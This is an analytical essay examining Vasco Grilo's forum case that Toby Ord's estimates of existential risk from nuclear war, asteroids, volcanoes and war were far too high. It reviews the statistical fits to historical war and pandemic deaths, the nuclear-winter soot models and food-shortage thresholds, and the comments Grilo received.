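# Vasco Grilo's case that Toby Ord overestimated nuclear and other existential risks

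## What did Toby Ord estimate, and what does Vasco Grilo dispute?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity permanently loses its long-term potential, either because everyone dies or because the survivors never recover from ruin or tyranny. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave personal estimates of these risks for the following hundred years. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause at 1 in 6. Most of that comes from new technology, including 1 in 10 for AI that its makers fail to align with human values and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Ord put the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, from supervolcanic eruptions at 1 in 10,000, and from asteroids and comets together at 1 in a million.

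Vasco Grilo writes on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. In a February 2024 post, Grilo combined war statistics with a model of nuclear winter and estimated that nuclear war has about a 6 in a trillion chance per year of killing everyone. Ord's figure works out to 1 in 100,000 per year. Grilo discloses in the post contract work for ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Grilo also thinks Ord's numbers for asteroids, volcanoes and AI are too high, and concludes that donors who want to prevent extinction should fund work on AI risk rather than nuclear war.

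### How precise the estimates are

In the table's caption, Ord says that the numbers show the right order of magnitude and that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The forum user MichaelA, who quotes the caption in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even that surprisingly confident for such a topic. A commenter there pointed out that a factor of 3 is about the error that rounding to the nearest power of ten allows, since the halfway point between two powers on a logarithmic scale is √10 (about 3.16) times the lower one. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord likewise says that the figures are rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten.

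ÓhÉigeartaigh argues in *Extinction of the human species* that any estimate of extinction risk is deeply uncertain, because human extinction would take events that have been very rare in history or have never happened. That is equally a reason to expect large errors in Ord's table and in Grilo's. But their estimates for nuclear war differ by a factor of more than a million, which is too large a gap for rounding to explain.

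### From a century to a year

Ord's numbers cover a century and Grilo's a single year, so a comparison needs a conversion. If the annual risk p stays constant, the chance of getting through a hundred years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself a hundred times. Setting that equal to 1 − P, where P is the risk for the century, gives

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100).

For AI, with P = 0.1, p comes to 0.00105. For the smaller risks the formula hardly differs from dividing by 100.

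| Risk | Ord, existential risk per century | Ord, per year | Grilo, extinction risk per year | Ord's annual figure divided by Grilo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 0.105% | 0.001% | 105 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 5.93 × 10⁻¹² | 1.69 million |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.38 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 29.6 million |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in a million | 10⁻⁸ | 2.20 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 455,000 |

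Grilo guesses that the risk from AI is 1 in 100,000 a year, starting from how often species die out. Ord gives the same figure for nuclear war.

The estimates also cover different periods. Ord's covers the century from 2021 to 2120, while Grilo's is for a random year between 2025 and 2050. If Ord expects most of the danger late in the century, converting his figure to an annual risk overstates his estimate for the next few decades, though the risk would have to rise extraordinarily to explain a gap of six orders of magnitude.

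### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The two columns also cover different outcomes. Grilo's covers only human extinction, while Ord's includes futures in which people survive but civilisation never recovers, or in which a permanent dystopia takes hold. Readers often confuse the two. For example, the headline of the news article *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) mentions only extinction, although Ord's 1 in 6 is the wider figure. Grilo acknowledges that the columns "are not directly comparable" but still has the impression that Ord greatly overestimated the risk of the rarest and worst outcomes.

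A commenter on the forum complained that *The Precipice* defines existential risk broadly but then discusses war and eruptions almost entirely in terms of immediate extinction. Ord replied, a few months after Grilo's post, that the working assumption for nuclear war was that direct extinction and the collapse of civilisation contribute about equally to the risk. Collapse was perhaps ten times as likely as extinction, but had a 90% chance of being followed by recovery. Using the broader definition, which counts unrecovered collapse as well as extinction, therefore roughly doubled the estimate.

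Direct extinction makes up about half of Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war, or 1 in 2,000 per century (5 × 10⁻⁶ per year). Grilo has used that figure in later comparisons, along with 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year for volcanoes. Counting only direct extinction halves the gaps between Ord's estimates and Grilo's, to factors of 843,000 for nuclear war and 14.8 million for volcanoes.

Even if the direct risk of extinction were negligible, half of Ord's figure would remain. That half rests on separate judgements that there is about a 1 in 200 chance per century of nuclear war bringing down civilisation, and a 1 in 10 chance that civilisation then never recovers. Someone who accepts Grilo's extinction estimate and keeps those two judgements ends up with an existential risk of 1 in 2,000 for the century. Grilo needs a separate argument about collapse to bring the existential risk down a millionfold.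 Ord also said in the same comment that the estimates left out nuclear war's role as a risk factor, such as its effect on how a world on the brink of war might handle other dangers.

### Asteroids as a test case

Asteroids offer the best check on the dispute, because astronomers can count the large ones and calculate how often they hit Earth. Grilo considers the asteroid risk estimates arguably the most robust, and he takes the gap between his and Ord's as a sign that Ord's other figures are too high.

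Grilo's number comes from Salotti (2022), *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, which counts only bodies at least 100 km across. An impact of that size would have enough energy to kill all life on the surface and boil off the top 200 metres of the oceans. Salotti concludes from the literature that some places on Earth would still be safe after a 10 km impact. He treats the extinction risk from giant asteroids as negligible because they would normally give centuries of warning, enough time to settle Mars. The remaining risk comes from giant comets on long orbits, which would give a few years' warning at most. Salotti estimates that about 1.5 of them cross the Earth's orbit, that each returns roughly every 165,000 years, and that each pass has a 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ chance of a collision. These estimates give a risk of 2.2 × 10⁻¹² per century.

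Nearly all of Ord's 1 in a million must come from asteroids and comets under 10 km across. *The Precipice* puts the chance of a collision with an asteroid over 10 km in the next hundred years below 1 in 150 million, and Ord guesses that comets of that size pose a similar risk. Together they come to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, little more than 1% of his total. This fits one of his research recommendations, listed on an EA Forum topic page, to improve models of impact winters (the cold and dark that follow a large impact), especially for asteroids of 1 to 10 km.

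Suppose every impact by an asteroid larger than 10 km destroys humanity's future and no smaller one does. The annual risk is then 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 75 times below Ord's figure and about 6,000 times above Grilo's. The definition might well explain the factor of 75, since a 5 km asteroid could leave survivors who never rebuild. The factor of 6,000 looks more like a disagreement about how large an impact has to be to kill everyone.

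Grilo's choice here is extreme. A 100 km object would leave nowhere on the surface safe, but smaller ones might also cause human extinction, and Salotti's total excludes everything between 10 and 100 km. An anonymous reviewer of Grilo's draft guessed that comets over 10 km are 500 times as common as those over 100 km and would cause extinction in a fifth of cases, which would multiply the risk by 100. Grilo reported the guess but kept Salotti's figure, and admitted to not having looked into the studies behind the claim about 10 km impacts. Salotti also allows for one or two orders of magnitude of error. With the reviewer's correction, Ord's number is still about 4,500 times Grilo's, so it looks too high as an estimate of extinction risk, though the factor of 455,000 in the table probably overstates the difference.

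### Would another species take over?

Grilo also argues that existential risk is well below extinction risk, because another species able to steer the future might evolve after we died out. Humans eventually evolved after an asteroid 10 to 15 km wide ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If a similar impact killed us, the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years or so, leaving time for this to happen again.

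Grilo treats the wait for such a species as an exponential distribution, the standard model for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. With a mean of 66 million years, the chance that no such species appears within a billion years is e^(−1000/66), or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. A commenter objected that this assumes a billion years without another large impact. Grilo agreed and reasoned that, since such impacts also come about every 66 million years, an impact would come before the species half the time, which doubles the average wait to 132 million years. The chance of no recovery then becomes e^(−1000/132), or 0.0513%, about 1,950 times the earlier figure.

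The doubling doesn't follow from Grilo's assumptions, under which the mean stays at 66 million years. With an exponential distribution, the expected time remaining is the same however long the wait has already lasted, so an impact that sends evolution back to the start doesn't add to the expected wait. The commenter's objection holds only if intelligence takes a long series of steps that an impact can undo, which an exponential distribution can't represent.

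A worse problem is that the 66 million years is a single observation, and one we were bound to make in some form, since only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to measure the delay. Grilo sets this aside ("at least ignoring anthropics"), but the answer depends heavily on it. The chance of no recovery is 14% if the true mean is 500 million years, and 37% if it is a billion. Grilo also assumes that the successors would have values about as good as ours. And Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of *humanity's* potential, so on a plain reading human extinction counts as one, whatever evolves afterwards. The 0.0513% is best left out of the comparison, and Grilo's case against Ord's extinction figures doesn't depend on it.

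### Volcanoes

Grilo's volcano estimate is the product of three numbers. The first is the annual chance of an eruption worse than that of Toba in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, which Grilo puts at 1 in 74,002. The second is a 0.25% chance that such an eruption cools the planet's surface by at least 5°C. Grilo relies on a climate-modelling paper by McGraw and colleagues (2024), which found that cooling probably can't exceed 1.5°C however large the eruption, because bigger eruptions produce bigger sulphate particles, which block less sunlight for their mass. Only the paper's most pessimistic curve reaches 5°C. Two errors together would put the true cooling beyond that curve, and Grilo gave each a 5% chance and multiplied them to get 0.25%. The third number, which reduces the estimate most, is a one in a million chance that people die out after such cooling. Grilo bases it on the typical lifespan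 of a mammal species, a million years, and not on anything specific to volcanoes.

A volcanologist who replied on the forum agreed that eruptions alone carry an extremely low risk of extinction, but objected to nearly everything else. The volcanologist said that the estimate relies on one new paper in a field whose models disagree, and that tree-ring records suggest an eruption around the year 540, far smaller than Toba, cooled parts of the world by more than 1.5°C. Grilo answered, fairly, that the calculation uses 5°C. The volcanologist's main worry was that a large eruption could leave the world less able to withstand the next disaster, which an estimate of direct extinction risk doesn't address.

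### Other forecasters

Ord's estimate of the risk of direct extinction from nuclear war, 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, lies between the median forecasts of two groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022. The contest defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The median among 88 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) was a 0.01% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2050, or 3.57 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The median among 13 experts on nuclear risk was 0.12%, or 4.29 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Grilo's estimate is 602,000 times lower than the superforecasters' and 7.23 million times lower than the experts'.

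Grilo concludes that the tournament's participants also massively overestimated the risk, and his view has some merit. Many participants wrote that they couldn't see the population falling below 5,000 even after an all-out war, and 10 of 161 entered a probability of exactly zero. Grilo suspects that people who don't understand an event well tend to pick moderate probabilities for the steps that lead to it, and nobody has a track record on events this rare. The participants also made their forecasts two years after Ord's book came out, so their agreement with him may not be independent. The medians do show that informed people who consider extinction from nuclear war rarely give estimates near 10⁻¹², but they are poor evidence on whether the right number is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹.

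### What Ord has said since

Ord gave the talk *The Precipice Revisited* three weeks before Grilo's nuclear post appeared, so it can't be a reply to Grilo. In it Ord said that nuclear risk had gone up since the book. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought the nuclear powers closer to war, the last arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in February 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, the source of about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had left the field. Ord gave no new figures, saying that none of the old ones had changed much.

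Ord also conceded in the talk, which helps Grilo's case, that with the arsenals of the time there was no known scientific pathway from all-out war to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. This was one reason Ord did not rate the risk higher. Ord's 1 in 2,000 for direct extinction must therefore be mostly an allowance for unidentified mechanisms or for larger arsenals later in the century, which Ord expected.

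Grilo presented the estimates to Ord at least twice on the forum, first under the comment about collapse and then under the text of the talk. In the second thread, Grilo wrote of having once deferred to Ord a lot but no longer doing so. Ord replied in the first thread to the other commenter, going on to discuss whether a second civilisation would find it harder to rise, but did not address Grilo's estimates. In the second, the people who took up the argument were Stephen Clare and a user called Linch. Both thought Grilo had allowed too little for the chance that the models are wrong, and Linch asked how the record of past wars could support a probability below one in a billion.

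## What do past wars say about the chance of a war that kills everyone?

Grilo's work on war began as a reply to Stephen Clare, whose forum post *How likely is World War III?* put the chance of an extinction-level war between 2023 and 2099 at about 1%. Clare built on *Only the Dead*, in which the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to the death tolls of past wars. Under that power law, any given war has a 1 in 200 chance of killing at least twice as many combatants as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion.

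Clare considered two possibilities. If the risk of war hasn't changed, a new war starts every two years, and each has a 0.06% chance of killing everyone. If the peace since 1945 is durable, a new war starts every five years, and each has half that chance. Clare chose this lower chance intuitively, without modelling it. Clare gave the two possibilities 35% and 65% credence, which makes the weighted total about 1%. Grilo uses 0.95%, or 0.0124% a year.

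### Where the power law has to fail

With a power law, multiplying the severity by a fixed factor divides the probability of exceeding it by a fixed factor too. On Braumoeller's curve, a war with 8 billion deaths is only about 17 times less likely than one twice as deadly as the Second World War, though it would kill more than 200 times as many people. The curve also gives a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 to a war with 80 billion deaths, which is impossible because only about 8 billion people are alive.

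So the power law must fail somewhere, but it could hold until nearly everyone is dead, or the true curve could bend below it much earlier. Grilo expected an early bend, partly because of research on solar storms. David Roodman had estimated the risk of a storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859, the most intense on record, and found it two orders of magnitude lower with a generalised Pareto distribution than with a power law. The generalised Pareto includes the power law as a special case, but has an extra parameter that lets the tail bend down and even stop at a maximum.

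### The first analysis: 1816 to 2014

For *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo used the Correlates of War dataset, which records combatants' deaths from fighting, disease and starvation but leaves out wars that killed fewer than 1,000 combatants in a year. He divided each year's deaths by the world population and kept only the worst 10% of years. In each of these roughly 20 years, deaths exceeded 0.0153% of the population, and in the worst year they reached 0.150%.

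Grilo then fitted 111 types of probability distribution to the logarithms of these shares and ranked them by how closely they matched a histogram of the data. Grilo assumed that combatants make up half of all war deaths, so extinction corresponds to combatant deaths equal to 50% of the population, over 300 times the share in the worst year on record. Grilo multiplied each distribution's probability of exceeding that level by 10%, because the distributions describe only the worst tenth of years. The median of the 100 best-fitting distributions gave an annual extinction probability of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴. If combatants make up only 10% of deaths, the probability rises to 9.02 × 10⁻¹⁰.

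Individual distributions put the annual chance of a war that kills everyone at between 0 and 2.95% (this range is from one of Grilo's comments; the highest figure in the post itself is 15.7%). The fitted power law gives 0.0122%, almost exactly Clare's figure. The data don't show which distribution is right, since 102 of them explain at least 99.7% of the variance. Such close fits are weak evidence, because Grilo set the number of histogram bars to the square root of the number of data points, which left each curve only four or five bars to match.

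The median also depends heavily on how many distributions the ranking includes. It is 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ with 100 distributions, but exactly zero with fewer than 84.

### The second analysis: 1400 to 2000

In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) repeated the exercise with Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog, which covers three times as many years and counts civilians as well as combatants. Old records miss most deaths, so Grilo asked Brecke what share they capture. Based on the answer, he assumed that records captured 4% of deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700, 22.5% in 1800, 90% in 1900 and 100% in 2000. He interpolated linearly between those years and scaled up the recorded deaths to match. Brecke warned that the guesses were "not much better than a wild-assed guess".

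The correction moves the worst years from the two world wars to the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, because it multiplies the recorded deaths for that period by 11 or 12. But the catalogue is most complete for Europe, where that war took place. Scaling up the total assumes that the rest of the world had its worst years at the same time.

The software's results were again so scattered that Grilo gave most weight to a simpler method. On a power law, the chance that a year's death share X exceeds x is

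P(X > x) = (m/x)^α,

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The slope of the line gives α, its height gives m, and the chance of extinction is the value at x = 1, or m^α. Grilo fitted such lines to the 2 worst years, the 3 worst, and so on up to all 601.

Grilo's estimate of the risk fell as he used fewer years. Using nearly half of all years gives about the same estimate as Clare's. Using only the years above 0.1% gives an annual risk of roughly 0.001%, and using only the 32 worst years gives 8.98 × 10⁻¹². Grilo argues that the most extreme years should count most for estimating extinction risk, and 32 of them seem like enough to him.

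However, the Thirty Years' War touched 31 calendar years, so those 32 points may come almost entirely from one war. The summary statistics are consistent with this. A year at the 95th percentile lost 0.597% of the world's people and one at the 90th only 0.215%, so about 31 years stand well apart from the rest, all between 0.6% and 0.99%. The line through them is steep because one war killed people at a fairly steady rate, so its slope is very weak evidence of how rare larger wars are. Grilo then extends the line by a factor of 100 in severity, to extinction. His estimate deserves much less confidence than a sample of 32 would normally justify.

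| Estimate of annual extinction risk | 1816–2014 data | 1400–2000 data |
|---|---|---|
| Median of fitted distributions | 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ (best 100) | 0 |
| Mean of fitted distributions | 0.132% (best 100) | 0.592% |
| Power law, worst 10% of years | 0.0122% | 0 |
| Generalised Pareto, worst 10% of years | 0 | 0.0350% |
| Power law, 32 worst years | not calculated | 8.98 × 10⁻¹² |

The generalised Pareto is the standard curve for tails in extreme value theory, the mathematics of record-breaking events. Its estimate is zero with the first dataset and nearly three times Clare's figure with the second, while the power law shows the reverse pattern. Grilo has an explanation for each mismatch: the first fit used logarithms, to which the theory doesn't directly apply, and the second curve visibly misses the data even though the software scored it above the power law. Still, because the results reverse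 when the dataset changes, the method can't support much of a conclusion either way.

### Median or mean?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Grilo should have averaged the distributions instead of taking the median. If ten models of the tail start out equally plausible and the data barely distinguish between them, they keep roughly equal weights, and the probability of extinction is close to the arithmetic mean of their estimates. For the best 100 distributions the mean is 0.132% a year, about 20 billion times the median. Jaime Sevilla, who has written on how to combine forecasts, saw the intuitive case for the median but also preferred the mean. Sevilla thought the gap showed that most of the uncertainty comes from the possibility of a fat tail, "and the priority is ruling it out".

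Grilo agreed in theory, since the models can't all be true at once, but not in practice. Adding the 34th distribution, which gives 0.0219%, to the best 33 raises the mean by about eight orders of magnitude, to 6.45 × 10⁻⁶. Grilo thinks one model shouldn't have that much influence. He also pointed out that medians have done better than means on the forecasting site Metaculus, and that the forecasting group Samotsvety has dropped its highest and lowest forecasts before combining the rest.

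I don't think forecasters are a good comparison here.

A forecaster who gives a very low number may know something, but these distributions are just the curves included in a programming library, so their median depends on which curves the library contains. Also, giving the power law even a 1% chance of holding all the way to extinction implies an annual chance of at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ that a war kills everyone. To get 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, one has to put the chance that the power law holds below 1 in a billion, which is hard to defend for the one curve that, as Clare noted, has some theoretical support in the study of war.

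The simple mean isn't credible either. A risk of 0.132% a year would have given humanity a 23% chance of dying out through war between 1816 and 2014, even though nuclear weapons didn't exist for most of that time.

### What the high estimates imply

Grilo's best counter is that any distribution giving at least a 0.0122% annual chance of a war that kills everyone must also imply at least a 14.8% chance of extinction once a war has killed 10% of humanity in a year. The power law implies a chance that high because, under it, a war that has killed 10% of humanity is as likely to go on to kill everyone as a war that has killed 1% is to reach 10%. But killing everyone means reaching people in every remote place, long after the fighting has lost any military purpose.

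Clare found this framing compelling. He called 14.8% high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and suggested that his own estimate might be 10 times too high. Grilo replied that the correction should be larger, because a distribution that makes extinction less likely after a 10% loss also tends to make the 10% loss less likely. The distribution with a conditional chance of 1.44% gives an annual extinction risk of 3.41 × 10⁻⁷, about 1/360 of Clare's estimate.

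This is a good reason to think that Clare's number is too high, but it doesn't justify one as low as 10⁻¹⁴. The power law puts the chance of a war that kills 10% of humanity in a year at about 0.08%. Even if only one in a million such wars led to extinction, the annual risk would be 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, some 13,000 times Grilo's prior. Grilo's median is lower mainly because it puts the annual chance of the 10% loss itself at 3.47 × 10⁻⁸, or once in 29 million years. For comparison, *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, which isn't limited to wars, puts catastrophes with a 10% death rate at about one in five centuries.

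### New weapons and linked years

Clare also doubted that wars since 1816 are the right guide to future ones. He argued that the Second World War was so large because globalisation and new weapons had changed how bad a war could get, and that this has changed again since. Grilo answered that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962, that military spending has not grown as a share of the world economy since 1960, and that better weapons tend to bring better defences. Grilo (2024), in *Variance of the annual conflict and epidemic/pandemic deaths*, also found that the share of people killed in conflicts fell by about a quarter per century from 1400 to 2000, though the year explains only 8% of the variation.

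None of this answers the objection, because no war in either dataset included a large nuclear exchange. Greenblatt made a similar point with asteroids. Applying the same method to two centuries of asteroid deaths would make an impact that kills a billion people look astronomically unlikely, and we know the risk is higher only because we have other evidence. Grilo replied that war requires much less extrapolation, because deaths in the worst war year were only 2.5 orders of magnitude short of extinction, compared with at least seven for the worst asteroid year. He added that the extinction risk from asteroids really is tiny, but Greenblatt had asked about a billion deaths.

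Clare also objected that Grilo treats each year as independent, although major wars last for years. This is a serious problem for the first analysis, where 12 of the roughly 20 worst years belong to the two world wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), which examines the yearly severity of wars since 1946, suggests the problem is worse, because it finds that large conflicts become large through escalation, with the fighting growing more intense over time. A terrible year therefore makes an even worse one more likely, and Grilo's curves don't account for this.

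Grilo prefers yearly shares because a war could kill 8 billion people over a century without ending humanity, if enough children were born meanwhile. The world population grew during both world wars. He also notes that his power law, fitted to years, and Clare's, based on whole wars, give risks within 2% of each other. But Clare's figure includes a halving by judgement and two subjective weights, so such a close match must be partly luck.

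### Aaron Clauset's criticism

Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for 20 years, commented on Grilo's plan and on a draft. He warned against reading much into a downward bend among the largest events, because there are so few of them that chance has a large effect, and even data drawn from a true power law will often seem to bend down. Grilo accepted that the bend is weak evidence but held that it is still some evidence, particularly as deaths cannot exceed the world population. The warning applies even more strongly to the second analysis, which relies on the largest events.

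Clauset also said that a high share of explained variance doesn't show a good fit when the data have a heavy tail. The proper procedure would be to test which distributions are statistically plausible, keep only those, and refit them to resampled data to see how much the answer changes. Grilo did not do this. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) had earlier compared the power law with other distributions on war data and found no reason to prefer it, which suggests that this procedure wouldn't settle the matter.

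Clauset's overall view was that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science", and that nobody should believe the estimates are accurate in the extreme tail. Grilo replied that Clauset had published his own extrapolation in *Science Advances* in 2018, which gave a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within 1,339 years. This reply is fair up to a point, but a billion deaths is much closer to the data than extinction is. Grilo also conceded that all his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

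### Terrorism and pandemics

Grilo had already studied terrorist attacks in the same way and found an astronomically low risk of extinction. The results again varied a lot with the type of distribution, but there even a power law gave a tiny number. The results for pandemics were different. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* takes epidemic deaths from 1500 to 2023, spreads each epidemic's deaths evenly over its years, and fits power laws to ever fewer of the worst years. The estimated annual risk of extinction fell to 0.0206%, rose to 0.0823%, fell to about one in a million, and rose to 0.001%. Only the last fit, to the two worst years, gave an astronomically low figure, 1.46 × 10⁻³⁴. Grilo sensibly refused to trust two data points and concluded that, on priors, a pandemic could possibly cause human extinction.

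The method doesn't always return a negligible risk, which counts in its favor. But its estimate changes by almost 29 orders of magnitude when it uses the two worst years instead of the three worst. The two worst years, 1519 and 1520, have nearly equal death shares (10.1% and 10.3%), so the line through them is almost vertical. Similarly, the dip to one in a million comes from including 1545 to 1548, four years with nearly equal death shares. Spreading an epidemic's deaths evenly over its years produces such clusters, much as a long war does in the conflict data.

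Correcting for missing records has a large effect here too. Grilo asked the first author how complete the epidemic dataset was, got no answer, and reused Brecke's guesses about the completeness of war records. Those guesses multiply the recorded deaths for 1520 by about 16.

Commenters gave other reasons for doubt. One had found that a power law with a cut-off fits the same dataset well and makes extreme pandemics much less likely. Another suspected that the huge death tolls of the 1500s came from European diseases reaching the Americas, which can't happen again on that scale, and added that the data don't cover engineered pandemics. Grilo agreed and guessed that the chance of a natural pandemic causing extinction is below 10⁻¹⁰ per year, nearly 10,000 times below the lowest result from more than two years of data. He is probably right to set the prior aside, given what we know about how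 diseases spread. Clare also wants to set the prior aside for war, but he would raise the estimate because of what we know about weapons.

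## How did Grilo calculate the risk of extinction from nuclear war, and does the figure hold?

Grilo didn't rely on past wars alone. He also made an inside-view estimate, meaning one built from the steps that would lead from a nuclear attack to extinction. It is the product of three probabilities:

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 10⁻⁶ = 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

Grilo's calculation uses a 1.31% chance each year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.22% chance that the world then can't produce enough calories for everyone, and a one in a million chance that such a shortage kills every human.

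Grilo's figure of 1.31% for the annual chance of a nuclear attack is fairly solid. In January 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack before 2050, and Grilo spread that over 26 years. Nuclear attacks took place in one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023, which gives almost the same annual rate, 1.27%.

### The chance of a worldwide food shortage

Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight and cause a nuclear winter, a period of cold in which crops fail. Grilo ran a simulation with a million random draws to estimate how often there would be enough soot to cause a worldwide food shortage. Each draw set the number of detonations, the share that hit cities, and the amount of soot per kiloton of explosive yield.

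Grilo also used Metaculus forecasts to estimate the number of detonations. Forecasters gave a 39% chance that a nuclear war would involve more than 100 detonations and an 11% chance that it would involve more than 1,000. The curve Grilo fitted to these forecasts has a mean of about 350 detonations, out of 12,500 warheads in the world. The forecasts for the share of detonations that would be countervalue (aimed mainly at cities or other civilian targets) had a 25th percentile of 3.7% and a 75th percentile of 63%, which gives a mean of 34.8%. Grilo set the yield of each countervalue detonation at 121 kilotons, an average adjusted for the area that warheads of different sizes can destroy.

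The simulation counts soot only from countervalue detonations. But Grilo quotes the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, who points out that American "counterforce" targets include leaders and industries as well as missile silos. Some of those targets are in cities and would burn too. If every detonation produced as much soot as a countervalue one, the average total soot would be about three times as high.

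Grilo took the threshold for a shortage from Xia and colleagues (2022), who modelled the world's food supply after nuclear wars of different sizes. They measured soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. In the second year after a war, 47 Tg would leave 2,380 kilocalories per person per day, and 150 Tg would leave 1,080. Grilo drew a straight line between these points to find where the supply falls to the minimum of 1,910:

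47 + (150 − 47) × (2,380 − 1,910) / (2,380 − 1,080) = 84.2 Tg.

This assumes that the whole world shares its food equally, that people eat all the edible crops now fed to livestock, and that households waste nothing. With no international trade, the threshold is only about 10 Tg. Grilo doesn't expect countries to share everything, but he thinks measures missing from the study, such as hardier crops, more cropland, better rationing and food aid, would have a similar overall effect.

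An anonymous reviewer objected that people had died on 1,700 kilocalories a day in the Second World War. Grilo answered that adults in a village in Papua New Guinea had lived on 1,680, and that people would have to survive the worst level for only about two years.

### The dispute over soot

Smoke matters much more if it reaches the stratosphere. According to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), rain and other processes clear particles from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but particles in the stratosphere can stay there for years.

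Two groups of scientists disagree about how much soot would get there. Grilo derived 0.00215 Tg per kiloton from the work of Brian Toon, who belongs to the group around Alan Robock at Rutgers University. He derived 0.0000315 Tg, 68 times less, from the work of Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The estimates differ partly because Reisner's group assumed about 1 gram of burnable material per square centimetre, while other simulations have used 16 grams. Reisner's group used the lower figure because Indian and Pakistani cities consist largely of concrete.

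The Los Alamos work has errors that could make its estimates too low or too high. It simulated dry smoke plumes, although water vapour releases heat as it condenses, which lifts the smoke higher. Tarshish and Romps (2022) concluded that dry simulations "should not be used" to study how high firestorm smoke rises. On the other hand, the model assumes that all the carbon in the burnt fuel becomes soot, whereas David Denkenberger, the co-founder of ALLFED, assumed that only 1% to 4% of the burnt material does.

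The table shows how the two values affect Grilo's threshold. The calculations aren't in his post but follow from its inputs. The last column applies Grilo's average countervalue share of 34.8% to a war with 2,000 detonations, the largest of the National Academies' four scenarios.

| Soot estimate | Soot per countervalue detonation | Countervalue detonations needed for 84.2 Tg | Soot from a war with 2,000 detonations |
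|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Los Alamos) | 0.0038 Tg | 22,000 | 2.7 Tg |
| Midpoint on a logarithmic scale | 0.031 Tg | 2,700 | 22 Tg |
| High (Rutgers) | 0.26 Tg | 320 | 180 Tg |

At the low value, a worldwide shortage would take more warheads than exist. At the high value, 320 detonations over cities would be enough, and a war with 2,000 detonations would produce twice the soot needed.

Grilo gave the Rutgers and Los Alamos groups equal weight. He used a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the groups' values one standard deviation on either side of the middle. About 16% of the draws therefore have more soot per kiloton than even the Rutgers value. By a rough recalculation, those draws produce more than half of the shortages in the simulation, and using the Rutgers value alone would raise the 4.22% to about 10%. Giving Los Alamos equal weight therefore lowers Grilo's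 extinction estimate by little more than a factor of two.

The dispute makes a bigger difference to the estimated number of deaths. In 2023 Grilo estimated 12.9 million expected famine deaths from nuclear winter before 2050. Using only the Rutgers value would make that figure about eight times higher, and using only the Los Alamos value would cut it to about an eighth.

The number of detonations is also open to challenge. Grilo's forecasts imply that a war with more than 100 detonations has a 28% chance of passing 1,000. ALLFED has argued that a war between major powers would probably use far more of the deployed weapons, because each side would fear losing its land-based missiles and bombers if it didn't launch them. One expert put the chance of passing 1,000 at 80% to 90% if the United States or Russia took part. That estimate isn't directly comparable with the forecasts, which also cover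 wars between smaller powers, but 4.22% could well be too low.

### What newer research changes

The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not say how their scenarios would affect the climate. They concluded that uncertainty builds up at each step from detonation to famine, and that fires and their emissions are among the least understood parts. Researchers lack good data on what would burn in a modern city, how rubble burns, and how much soot rain would remove. These findings give no reason to drop either soot value, and they support Grilo's use of a wide range, though not the particular range he chose.

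Jehn's 2026 review, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, written with input from ALLFED, reports that views on soot still range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed". The evidence on food has grown, but it points in both directions. Rivers and colleagues (2024) found that continued trade and rapid adaptation could prevent many or all of the famine deaths, and a 2025 study found that moving crops to more suitable regions could greatly reduce the losses. But another 2025 study found that even smaller nuclear wars would severely disrupt the food trade. Shortages of fertiliser and pesticides could also cut harvests by up to 70%, partly on top of the losses from cold. Nobody has yet calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter.

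The trade findings challenge Grilo's estimate most, because his 84.2 Tg threshold depends on food reaching the people who need it, or on other measures making up for the shortfall. The threshold for a world without trade is 10 Tg, which about 40 countervalue detonations would reach at the Rutgers soot value. But if trade stopped, importing countries would starve while exporters kept their food, which could kill billions of people without coming close to killing everyone.

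### One in a million

None of this can raise Grilo's estimate to Ord's. If a nuclear war happened every year and always caused a worldwide shortage, Grilo's formula would still give an extinction risk of only 10⁻⁶ a year, a fifth of the 5 × 10⁻⁶ he attributes to Ord for direct extinction. Grilo's low estimate depends almost entirely on the one in a million chance that a shortage leads to extinction.

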